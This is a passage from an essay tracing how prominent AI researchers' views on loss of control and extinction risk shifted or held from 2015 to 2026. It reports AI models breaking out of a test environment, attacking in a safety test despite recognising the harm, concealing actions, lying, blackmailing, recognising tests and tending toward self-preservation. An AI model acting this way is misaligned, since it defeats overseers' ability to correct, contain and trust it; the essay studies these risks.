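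Littman's panel thought that fully general AI was still far off, but its tone on control was new. It wrote that losing meaningful control over AI systems becomes more worrying as they grow more capable and as society builds them into its infrastructure. It pointed to research on machines that depend less on explicit objectives, because these are easy to get wrong. This research is Russell's programme. The panel's discussion of dangers was still mostly about present ones, such as surveillance, weapons, disinformation and discrimination in medicine.

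### Dismissal, deferral or reassurance

Of all these texts, only Stanford's first report contains a real dismissal, the claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible. The White House subcommittee responsibly deferred the problem by asking for research and for someone to monitor milestones. Dietterich and Horvitz recommended research while trying to calm the public. The texts from the ACM and the Partnership on AI, like the roadmap, contain nothing specific about superintelligence. This omission is hard to interpret, since a society may ignore the subject because it finds the idea absurd, has more pressing business, or has members who disagree.

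It is hard to reassure people about a risk and recommend research on it in the same article. A reader who learns that experts consider a risk very small and far away has little reason to fund research on it, and a doctoral student has little reason to choose it as a subject. The reassurance also made better headlines. Digital Trends wrote its story about that, not about the call for deeper study of temporary losses of control.

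These statements were also only partly independent of one another. Horvitz convened the AAAI panel, founded and funded the Stanford project, co-wrote the 2015 article and helped lead the Partnership on AI. In a 2017 editorial for *Science*, which the Computing Community Consortium (2017) reprinted, he wrote that fears of superintelligence echoed "themes from age-old stories". His view was moderate and he argued for it openly. But someone who cited AAAI's leaders, Stanford and the Partnership as three separate authorities in 2016 would have been relying on him each time.

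### The reports of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, AAAI published a report on the future of AI research, with chapters on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and on ethics and safety. Its president, Francesca Rossi, who had joined LeCun's 2019 debate, led a panel that included Brooks, Etzioni, Dietterich and Horvitz as well as Russell. Most respondents to the panel's survey doubted that scaling would be enough to produce AGI. About 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control such systems, but 77% thought that designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits mattered more than pursuing AGI directly. Neither figure measures dismissal of the risk, since a person can oppose a halt and still fear a catastrophe.

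Stanford's third report came out on 10 November 2026. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge chaired its panel of 12. The panel included Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook with Russell, and Toby Walsh, who had argued in 2016 that the singularity might never be near.

| Stanford report | On danger | On more general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | No cause for concern about an imminent threat to humankind | Superhuman robots are probably impossible |
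| 2021 | Loss of control becomes more concerning as systems become more capable | Still far off, despite important progress |
| 2026 | Risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" | Powerful general-purpose tools are "an everyday reality", in Wooldridge's words |

The new wording almost exactly reverses what Dietterich and Horvitz wrote in January 2015. It appears in one of the 12 main findings listed by Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. The finding does not specify which risks the panel meant, and none of the 12 mentions superintelligence or extinction. The most specific is about cybersecurity, where the panel said that people abuse AI and that powerful AI systems might themselves cause harm.

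Constantin (2026) reported in *Stanford AI100 report* that Wooldridge's panel thought that scaling was running short of data and computing power, and that AI was "not yet paying its way". These doubts make the panel's remark about science fiction more telling than the same remark from a company selling AI. The 2016 panel had been willing to say what was probably impossible, but Wooldridge's panel admitted that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be in 2026, and it expected the next five years to be just as surprising.

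Governments have also set up their own bodies. More than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society unprotected if they wait for conclusive data. The White House subcommittee had mainly considered the risk of acting too early.

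On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 experts, published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, on the Hugging Face break-in. Bengio is also one of this panel's chairs, so the official warnings of 2026 depend on him somewhat as the reassurances of 2016 depended on Horvitz. The panel's default reading is close to LeCun's, that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. But the panel is more concerned that current training can lead agents to "adopt goals of their own", knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Ten years earlier, Stone and colleagues had reassured the public partly by saying that no machine had lasting goals and intent. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

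## Researchers who withdrew or softened their dismissal

Yoshua Bengio now leads official bodies that warn about loss of control over AI, but journalists used to go to him for reassurance. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, an interview of 29 January, Knight (2016) asked him whether researchers might accidentally "unleash the demon", as Musk had put it. Bengio replied that nobody had suddenly found a magical recipe, and that some people were "grossly overestimating the progress that has been made". He said machines were "still so stupid" that he used to think "artificial stupidity" would be a better name for the field.

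He doubted that a machine would improve itself out of control, because learning systems improved very slowly, by working through millions of examples, and only at specialised things. He also named two large gaps: machines could not yet learn well without labels, and they could not understand language. He would say a machine understood a paragraph if it could answer any question about it as reasonably as a person would, and he thought this was still far off. He wanted people to discuss AI's consequences, but he worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about computers taking over.

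His view had begun to shift before the end of the year. In a comment on the forum thread *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, David Krueger, then a doctoral student in his laboratory, wrote that they had discussed the issue several times and that Bengio "has moved on this issue". In January 2017, just after the Asilomar conference, Conn (2017) suggested in *Yoshua Bengio Interview* that Bengio had not thought much about AI safety beforehand, and he answered "True". Stuart Russell's proposals had impressed him. He signed the conference's principles but objected to the one that asks designers to assure that a machine's goals match human values. He thought machines can't easily learn people's innate values from data and philosophers can't easily write them down, so a promise to do one's best would be more honest.

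Bengio doubted quite early that anyone could fully align a machine, and in 2019 he pressed Yann LeCun on the subject, but he carried on with his research. He explained why in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible* and understood the argument intellectually, but human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries away". He thought it would probably work quite differently from current systems, so he saw little point in designing safeguards for it. He was glad that some people studied safety and "quite content" to leave it to them. Andrew Ng held almost the same position.

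### What changed for Bengio in 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Yoshua Bengio had a "visceral" reaction and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust, according to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*. He first looked for ChatGPT's failures, and the ones he found suggested to him that it was still a long way from deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two, however, he decided that the best systems had more or less mastered language, which he had not expected at all.

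GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, was visibly better at reasoning. Bengio thought it likely that its basic design was unchanged and that it had just had more computing power, longer training, or more and better data. He had also spent over two years on a new training method that he hoped would supply the reasoning that neural networks lacked. If scale was providing part of that reasoning and his method might provide the rest, human-level AI could not be very far away. He lowered his estimate for its arrival to between 5 and 20 years, or 2028 to 2043, with 90% confidence.

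He changed his mind when the abilities he had called missing appeared decades before he expected them. In 2016 he had said what would persuade him that a machine understood language, and by 2023 the best systems could read a paragraph and answer most questions about it sensibly. He had also named learning without labels as a gap, and these systems got most of their knowledge that way. His earlier statements are an answer to a sceptic who says that a fluent chatbot simply impressed him, as chatbots have impressed people since the 1960s.

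He had other reasons besides the date. Programs such as AutoGPT had shown that people could cheaply turn a chatbot into an agent that pursued goals on the internet, and a small amount of extra training could turn a harmless model into a malicious one. He also began reading AI safety research and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. That spring, he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause.

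Most of the essay explains why this was hard to accept. Bengio wrote that researchers want to believe their work does good, so they look for reassuring arguments when someone tells them it may be destructive. He acknowledged that he might be biased in his new position too, and he criticised both people who express certainty about doom and people who call the worry science fiction. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

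He has since become more active and, for a while at least, more hopeful. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. The Singju Post (2026) summarised a February interview as an account of his move from deep anxiety to optimism. In September, a day before Canada and Germany awarded LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars, he told a reporter that AI agents might one day "not even need human beings anymore" to act in the physical world. He said "one extreme could be the destruction of humanity", and added that shutting down a banking system would be very serious too (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). By 24 November the headline on his interview with CBS News (2026) was "We're racing towards huge dangers".

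### Hinton and the minds that can share

Geoffrey Hinton never dismissed the danger in the way Bengio had. A reporter from The New Yorker overheard him talking to Nick Bostrom at the Royal Society in London in 2015. Hinton said he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070 and was "in the camp that is hopeless", because he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give "the usual arguments", but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

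The reporter then asked whether people could control such a machine. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring, but otherwise he saw no "good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence". He later called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks" in The New Yorker's *Geoffrey Hinton*. He did start campaigning late, but he had held Bostrom's view of control since at least 2015.

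Hinton's change of mind was about when machines would become smarter than people. In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, and he answered "That's not inconceivable" (Mogg, *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*). On 1 May he announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely, though he also said the company had behaved responsibly. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. Days later he gave a range of 5 to 20 years, the same as Bengio's, but without much confidence. Even the far end of that range, 2043, is 27 years before the earliest date he had given Bostrom.

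Hinton's main reason for changing his mind was that copies of a neural network can share knowledge faster than people can. Each brain is wired differently, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head, and people have to pass on what they know in words. Bengio, in an essay that credits Hinton with the argument, puts the rate of speech at 39 bits per second. Copies of a neural network have identical wiring, so ten thousand of them can each study something different, combine the changes to their connections, and all end up with what any of them learned.

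A network with a trillion connections, each stored as a 16-bit number, contains 16 trillion bits. Transmitting them at the rate of speech would take about 13,000 years. A data-centre link carrying 100 billion bits per second would take less than three minutes.

The gap is somewhat smaller than the comparison suggests, because many of those bits carry little information and a person can convey a useful idea in one sentence. But the comparison gives a reason to expect that machines that reach human level will soon pass it, which Bostrom had to argue from first principles. It is not evidence of when they will reach human level or what goals they will have.

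Hinton had been "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation in 2017, but he also began to suspect that it was a better learning method than the brain's. A large language model had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain but stored far more facts than any person. This inference is weaker than the one about sharing. The models were trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the facts they stored show that backpropagation can fit a lot of information into relatively few connections, but people still learn more from each example.

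In August 2025 Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should try to give AI something like a mother's instincts towards her baby, though he did not know how. His reason was that a baby's control of its mother, the exception he had mentioned in 2015, was the only case he knew of in which the less intelligent party controls the more intelligent one.

### One sentence in May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it. According to Obsolete, Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading laboratories.

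Both men had also signed the open letter of January 2015, but that letter did not name the danger. The new sentence named extinction, though it did not say how likely it was, when it might happen, what would cause it or what anyone should do. Signing was a good test of whether a researcher dismissed the risk, because someone who put the chance at 1% could sign in good conscience, while someone who thought the risk unreal, or thought talking about it harmful, could not easily sign.

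Few earlier sceptics signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Ng and LeCun were not among them. Russell, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg signed, but they had taken the danger seriously for years. Apart from Bengio, the most notable sceptic to sign was Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. In 2015 he had thought the risk small but already favoured early work on it, so he could have signed without changing his estimate much.

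### Marcus and the danger of mediocre machines

In 2018, Gary Marcus wrote that apocalyptic fears about AI seemed, for the time being, to be science fiction. In March 2023 he signed the pause letter, which surprised people who knew him as deep learning's most persistent critic.

Marcus denied that he had changed his mind. In an essay published soon after the letter, he wrote that he still did not think large language models had much to do with superintelligence, and did not expect machines to start rapidly improving themselves soon. He was afraid of mediocre AI because unreliable systems were spreading to very large numbers of people, companies were connecting them to other software, and criminals and propagandists could already use them. In May he testified to the US Senate alongside Altman and called for independent oversight of AI.

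Marcus's signature is a poor example of a sceptic coming round to Bostrom's view, although people have cited it as one. He thought that companies should not be giving everybody such brittle machines, whereas Rodney Brooks took the same evidence of brittleness to mean that the machines could not threaten anyone.

As models become more reliable, Marcus has less reason to fear mediocre AI, while anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument has more reason to fear capable AI. Models are now much better at many of the things Marcus listed in 2018, which weakens his original case for a pause, but a different case for one has also emerged.

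### Etzioni's canaries

Oren Etzioni changed his mind on different points at different times. In December 2014 he supported his argument about calculators by writing, in a passage excerpted by UW CSE, that current programs could not "pass science tests for fourth-graders". In 2019 Aristo, a program from his institute, answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions on an eighth-grade science test, excluding those with diagrams.

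He had never claimed that the problem was imaginary. He told The New Yorker in 2015 that the field would one day have to face deep philosophical questions. He had written a short paper on them decades earlier and decided that they were too remote to think about productively. He said that nobody responsible would predict anything remotely like human-level AI within five to ten years, and he asked to see the evidence.

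In February 2020 he described the evidence he would accept. His article in MIT Technology Review proposed "canaries", early signs that would show that human-level AI was getting closer. Victories at Go did not count, because he thought the credit belonged to the engineers who set up the problem. Here is how his four stand now:

| Etzioni's sign | What he saw in 2020 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI formulates its own learning problems | People frame every problem | Agents design and run machine learning experiments, but people still set most of the goals |
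| Cars drive as well as people | Dangerous failures in unusual situations | Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, within limited areas |
| AI doctors | Superhuman on some medical images only | Chatbots have diagnosed actors playing patients more accurately than family doctors, but none does a doctor's whole job |
| Substantive conversation on a rich topic | Alexa could not say what to do about a trophy too large for a carry-on bag | Any leading chatbot can do this |

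The fourth sign appeared with ChatGPT, less than three years after the article. The others are at various stages, and Etzioni might reasonably say that the first, which he considered the most basic, is incomplete. But he had quoted Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars and written, "Until the canaries start dying, he is entirely correct," and by that rule the comparison stopped being entirely correct in about 2023.

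The full text of the article survives in *Response to Oren Etzioni's “How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization”*, a forum post that answers it paragraph by paragraph. The post points out that Etzioni wanted signs that a breakthrough was near, yet also said that once one appeared there would be "ample time" to design off switches and decide what AI must never do. He gave no reason to expect that a sign would both indicate a coming breakthrough and leave that much time. In early 2020, the post compared this to refusing to fund disease control until an epidemic has started.

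It was still a real improvement on a flat dismissal, because Etzioni gave his critics something to hold him to.

Etzioni (2026) gave his latest position on 11 October 2026 in *Etzioni on AI*, where he described a video debate with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute about that summer's break-out from OpenAI's test environment. They agreed that the industry would not regulate itself successfully and that an AI system should get only the access it needs. They disagreed about whether the break-out was a case of rogue AI or human error, and Etzioni blamed the humans. He called Tegmark an AI "doomer". When the Seattle radio station KUOW had them on together some years before, it introduced both as optimists, and Tegmark said people needed "more focus on the upside".

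Etzioni no longer claims that it is too early to act, and he no longer trusts companies to act alone. He still distinguishes intelligence from autonomy, and his remedy follows from that distinction. If machines are dangerous only when people let them act freely, the obvious precaution is to restrict what they can reach. This works equally well against a machine with harmful goals, as long as the restrictions hold, which may be why he and Tegmark could agree on it while disagreeing about the cause of the danger.

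### Others who moved, in both directions

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, said in a podcast in the summer of 2023 that he had always thought machines could match human intelligence in principle, but had not worried because he thought this was very far off. Like Bengio and Hinton, he came to expect it sooner. He said the new language models had changed his mind, and that he found this traumatic.

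Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist in Texas, changed his mind about whether superintelligence risk could be usefully studied yet. Since the 2000s he had known people who worried about superintelligence, but his main objection was that he could not see how anyone would make progress without real systems to learn from. By 2022 such systems existed, and he took leave to work on safety at OpenAI. This supports a weaker version of Ng's claim that nothing useful could be done in 2015, at least for a theorist who wanted feedback from experiments.

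A few people who never dismissed the danger have become more worried. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and now works at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that leading figures in the field supported him.

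Fewer researchers have moved the other way, toward dismissal. Jürgen Schmidhuber was on Scott Alexander's list in 2015 for saying that Russell's concerns seemed reasonable. In May 2023, with Hinton's warnings in the news, he told the Guardian that such fears were misplaced and that most AI research aimed to make people's lives longer, healthier and easier.

Alex Turner retreated from his own theorem. In 2021 he and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of simplified environments, most possible goals give an agent reason to keep its options open, which usually includes not letting anyone switch it off. No earlier formal result had supported instrumental convergence so generally. Turner later said that he regretted the paper, and in March 2024 he argued that many of the standard arguments for extinction risk were wrong. The theorem concerns agents that choose the best possible plan for a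 given goal, and he saw little reason to think that training produces such agents. A reward changes a network's connections, but the network need not end up pursuing the reward. He did not conclude that AI was safe. In September 2026, *AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) included him and Hinton among the experts interviewed about the dangers of self-improving AI.

### Dates, goals and trust in others

Most of these researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner than they had before. That directly answers Ng's argument that it was too far off to worry about, and it weakens Brooks's argument that deep learning was too narrow to lead anywhere dangerous. It does not answer LeCun, since a machine that arrives early may still have no reason to harm anyone. Bengio and Hinton hardly needed to change their minds on that point, because they had already doubted that people could control such a machine. Their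 earlier dismissal rested only on their belief that it was far off, which made their position more fragile than it looked in 2016.

Bengio discussed AI systems' goals in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, an essay published on 11 September 2026. He described how developers first train a model to imitate human writing and then train it by trial and error, rewarding it for solving problems, completing tasks and pleasing human raters. "Nobody gives the system that survival goal," he wrote, but staying in operation helps with almost any task. Bengio was applying an older argument of Bostrom's to real training methods.

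Bengio's point about imitation is newer, and it bears on LeCun and Anthony Zador's argument that machines never went through natural selection. He suggests that models may pick up patterns of self-preservation without evolving themselves, because they learn to imitate text written by people, who did evolve. A model trained on a narrow objective or on video, the kind LeCun had in mind in 2019, would have this problem to a lesser degree.

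Bengio offers all this as hypotheses, and Turner's objection applies to part of it. Bengio expects more capable agents to behave increasingly like rational goal-seekers, so he predicts misbehaviour will get more severe unless developers change how they train models. If Turner is right, better training could remove bad habits one by one, because the agent would have no underlying goal that led it to resist. Turner's view better fits the newer Claude models that attacked less often when the UK institute replayed its July scenario, provided those models weren't simply recognising a test.

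Bengio and Etzioni also stopped assuming that others would take care of the problem. Bengio had left it to safety researchers, but when he read their work he found that they had no solution. Etzioni had assumed that there would be enough time, and then that engineers would use it well. Abandoning these assumptions removes a reason for inaction but does not show how large the danger is. None of these changes addresses the complaint that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms. Bengio still worries about misuse, as he did in 2016, and now also worries about loss of control.

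These reversals carry some weight for a reader outside the field because the researchers had little to gain professionally from them, and Hinton gave up a job at Google. But the reversals are not independent evidence. Bengio and Hinton were reacting to the same few systems in the same few months, and Bengio took one of his main arguments from a talk by Hinton. LeCun saw the same systems improve and did not change his mind.

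## Researchers who kept their position

LeCun has become blunter over the years. In Paris on 13 June 2023, six weeks after Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google, LeCun called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that it was "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot, and two years later he told Forlini he wasn't worried "at all". Andrew Ng, Michael Jordan, Rodney Brooks and Melanie Mitchell also still reject the warnings. Their conclusion has hardly changed since the 2010s, though they have changed some of their reasons for it.

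### Jet engines before anyone had built one

LeCun said in Paris that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. He compared asking how to make such machines safe to asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable, and he expected them to do the same with AI. He said that if people realise a design isn't safe, "you just don't build it".

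In Seoul on 12 October 2026, Yann LeCun again compared AI to jets, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, an article for a Korean news site. He now said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. He added that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no machine with superhuman powers can suddenly appear and rule over people.

The comparison depends on that gradual progress, because jet airliners became safe partly through accidents. In early 1954 two de Havilland Comets broke up in the air, killing 56 people. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it, as flights would, until metal fatigue split it open. Later designers knew what to avoid. If AI improves in small steps, its early failures should be small enough to learn from.

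Bostrom would reply that nobody can learn from the failure of a machine strong enough to resist correction. Malo Bourgon, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related point to a US Senate forum in December 2023. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, he argued that general AI systems are different and that people can't use "the same playbook" as for the last fifty years. One difference has since become visible. Metal cracks the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but some AI models now often state that they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of what they will do elsewhere.

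"You just don't build it" also requires every company that could build the machine to recognise the danger beforehand and hold back.

### What today's models lack

LeCun set out his technical case most fully in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika, a Google executive. They discussed three limits of large language models.

The first concerns prediction. A model can give a probability to every possible next word, because the vocabulary is limited. Nobody can do that for every possible next frame of a video, so a model that tries to predict each pixel does badly. LeCun wants systems to predict a simplified description that leaves out whatever is unpredictable. Physicists do this when they relate the pressure of a gas to its temperature and ignore the individual molecules.

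The second limit is that language models lack what LeCun calls a world model, a way of predicting the result of an imagined action. A machine with a world model could simulate different plans and choose one that reaches its goal, even in an unfamiliar situation. A pure language model just produces one word after another. LeCun acknowledged that some newer systems generate many answers and pick the best, but he considered this a very primitive kind of search.

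Experts can train a model on common questions, but there are endless uncommon ones, and a system that seemed brilliant can look stupid on those. He thinks the field needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" before machines match people, though he has no doubt that machines eventually will, in every domain. Even then, he expects people to stay in charge, much as a professor directs students who may be smarter.

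Some of this has changed since 2016, when he listed predictive learning, reasoning, attention and memory as the obstacles. He told Manyika that he had expected learning by prediction to succeed mainly with video, and that its success with text surprised him. In Seoul he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development.

The exception fits his theory, since computers can check the work in both fields. But it is a very large exception, because I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that are good at designing machines, and AI research consists largely of mathematics and software.

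LeCun argues that language models are limited, but that does not mean they are safe, as he has said himself. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported on 1 April, he said that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous", and by his account the agents that companies already sell do this. In Seoul he said developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, which is hard to reconcile with his remark to Manyika that training never covers all the uncommon questions.

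LeCun's remedy brings back an older worry, which Stuart Russell illustrated with a coffee-fetching robot. Like that robot, LeCun's machine would search for actions that bring about a state of the world specified by a person. LeCun would add safeguards that limit the search, and he may be right that they would work. His company, AMI Labs, is building world models for industry, as Constantin noted. But if his research succeeds, he can no longer cite the machines' weakness as a reason not to worry, and the safeguards alone will have to be enough.

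### One in ten million

Ng gave a number. In December 2023 he submitted a statement to the same Senate forum as Bourgon, and Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, wrote of extinction, "I just don't get it". To show how officials might estimate the risk, he divided an AI takeover within the next 100 years into three steps:

| Step | Ng's estimate |
|---|---|
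| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Under 0.1% |
| Other leading AI systems don't notice it and raise the alarm or stop it | Under 1% |
| It gains the ability to kill everyone | Under 1% |

Multiplying these gives one chance in ten million, or about one extinction every billion years. Ng stressed that the calculation was hypothetical and that some of its assumptions were debatable.

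This is a much better argument than the comparison with Mars. Someone asks a machine that is neither evil nor sentient to reduce carbon emissions, and it decides that the best way is to get rid of people. Russell and Bostrom had been describing this kind of failure. The argument also uses figures, so anyone who disagrees can say which one is wrong.

Multiplying the probabilities is unreliable because the steps may share a cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that this century brings machines nobody can control, and none of the three steps can happen without them. If such machines do arrive, there is a 10% chance that one of them adopts a lethal goal, and nothing would detect it or stop it. The separate probabilities of the steps are then 0.1%, 1% and 1%, which match Ng's figures. But the chance that all three happen is 1% × 10%, or one in a thousand, which is ten thousand times his result.

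The example is deliberately extreme. Ng could answer that he estimated each figure assuming the earlier steps had happened, which would make his arithmetic correct. But he would then have to defend the much bolder claim that a hostile system would have less than a 1% chance of getting the means to kill everyone, even after every other system had failed to stop it. He mentions the safeguards around nuclear weapons, but they hardly justify that much confidence about a machine that may be far cleverer than the people who designed those safeguards.

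For his first figure, Ng relied on the fact that the best systems already know people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. But in the UK institute's 2026 test, a model often described an attack as harmful when asked separately, and attacked anyway. Ng also estimated a century of risk partly from the systems of 2023. Bengio (2023) told the same forum in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten.

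On 17 September 2026 Ng told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science". Constantin observed that Ng's wording had barely changed in three years. Ng had changed more between 2015, when he saw nothing productive to do about the danger, and 2023, when he asked Congress to fund government agencies to work out how likely it was. He called the danger "a phantom" in 2016, and in 2023 he used the word again, writing that non-profits create "phantoms" so they can raise money to fight them.

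### Minds from science fiction

Jordan told Cerf in late September 2026 that superintelligence was not absurd but "a science-fiction term". He had said much the same about the singularity in 2014. He was happy for people to discuss it as science fiction, but thought it was very harmful as the main way of talking about AI.

Jordan argues that the real dangers come from badly built systems of data, machines and people. He gave an example in a 2019 essay in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. An ultrasound scan of his unborn child showed white spots near the heart, and a geneticist said that these raised the risk of Down syndrome to one in 20. A test could confirm the diagnosis or rule it out, but it had about a one in 300 chance of killing the fetus. Jordan looked up the research and found that the figures came from an older British machine with a lower resolution, so the spots on the newer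 scan were probably noise. He and his wife declined the test, and the baby was healthy. He calculated that many thousands of people had probably received the same diagnosis that day, and that some healthy babies had died as a result.

The story is a good reason to care about dull failures, but it isn't evidence against other kinds. Jordan's direct argument against the case for superintelligence is weaker. He summarised Hinton as believing that people have worked out how the brain works, can reproduce it in silicon, and can then make endless copies that pool what they learn and improve exponentially. He said none of these steps was credible. But Hinton's argument doesn't need the first step, because he thinks neural networks may learn in a different and better way than brains. Copying and pooling are already routine in training large models. Jordan's objection to the last step is stronger,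 since pooled learning does not guarantee that abilities will grow exponentially.

Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, has a more philosophical objection. In a 2019 New York Times essay, she responded to Russell, who had imagined a machine that restores carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level by eliminating people. (Ng later used nearly the same scenario.) Mitchell doubted that a machine could be clever enough to outwit everyone and still fail to understand what the request meant. She argued that human intelligence is intertwined with emotions, desires and a sense of self, and that nobody has shown that an engineer could create intelligence without them.

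Melanie Mitchell defended her scepticism about existential risk from AI at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023. She and Yann LeCun argued against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, while Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it. Mitchell and LeCun won under the organisers' rules because they changed a few people's minds, though nearly two-thirds of the audience still agreed with the motion at the end.

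If Mitchell is right, the orthogonality thesis is wrong, or at least irrelevant to any machine that people could build. The evidence since then is mixed. Language models usually understand what a request means, as she would expect of anything intelligent. But Russell's machine could understand a request and still pursue something else, as the model in the UK test did even though it could describe the harm. Models have also solved open mathematical problems without a body or a childhood, so intelligence seems more separable from the rest of human nature than she thought.

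Mitchell has addressed chatbots' misbehaviour in her writing. Her newsletter's archive page lists a July 2025 column for *Science* about why chatbots lie and blackmail, and a September 2025 reply to the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman titled "Magical Thinking on AI".

### Predictions with dates

Brooks did something that few people on either side have done. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and spaceflight, and promised to mark them every year until 2050. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judged that they had held up pretty well and that he had, if anything, been too optimistic. In the middle of the year, Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, settled seven more ahead of time. That left 19 open, none due before 2030. These are some of the ones about AI and robots:

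| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Right, though he had no idea it would be language models |
| A conversational agent with long-term context | In use in 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that carries a package from a van to inside the front door | In use no earlier than 2028 | Right, called early |
| A robot that gives the elderly several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Right, called early |
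| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of people's | Not before 2050 | Open |

Brooks's predictions have a respectable record, especially on driverless cars, where many companies promised far more than they delivered. But a prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year comes true even if the event never happens. Six of the seven predictions he settled in mid-2026 were of this kind. The seventh, that space tourists would be making short flights more than once a week by 2026, was wrong. Brooks also judges his own predictions, though he openly labels the awkward cases "hemming and hawing".

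Driverless taxis are one of those cases, and also his best evidence that machines depend on people more than they seem to. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights. Waymo's taxis can treat an unlit signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

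But Waymo's cars don't need hands to get their doors closed, because people are paid through an app to do it. A dangerous system similarly might not need a dexterous robot if it could pay people to do physical work or trick them into it.

The last row of the table comes closest to a prediction about superintelligence, since Brooks thought a malevolent machine would have to understand people. In 2014 he expected volitional AI to take centuries. In *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto* (2017), he ruled out benevolent or malevolent AI only for "the next few decades". A few months later he predicted that a robot with any real idea of itself or of people would not arrive until after 2050. The later claims are compatible with the first but much weaker.

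In 2025 he added predictions for the following ten years, including that language models will need a lot of machinery to keep them "boxed in", mostly to prevent made-up facts. People who fear losing control of AI also want good containment, and none of his predictions covers what a capable system with no understanding of itself might do if it escaped.

### Old reasons and new ones

| | Main reasons up to about 2019 | Main reasons since 2023 |
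|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Important kinds of learning are missing; machines have no drives | Language models can't plan or understand the physical world; engineers will add safeguards; people who warn have an agenda |
| Ng | Perhaps hundreds of years away; nothing useful to do yet | Several unlikely failures would have to coincide; companies and non-profits gain from fear |
| Jordan | Science fiction; understanding the brain may take centuries | Science fiction; the incidents are bad engineering; calls to slow down are theatre |
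| Brooks | Centuries away; machines understand nothing | Not before 2050; machines still rely on people |
| Mitchell | Intelligence can't be separated from common sense and values | Much the same |

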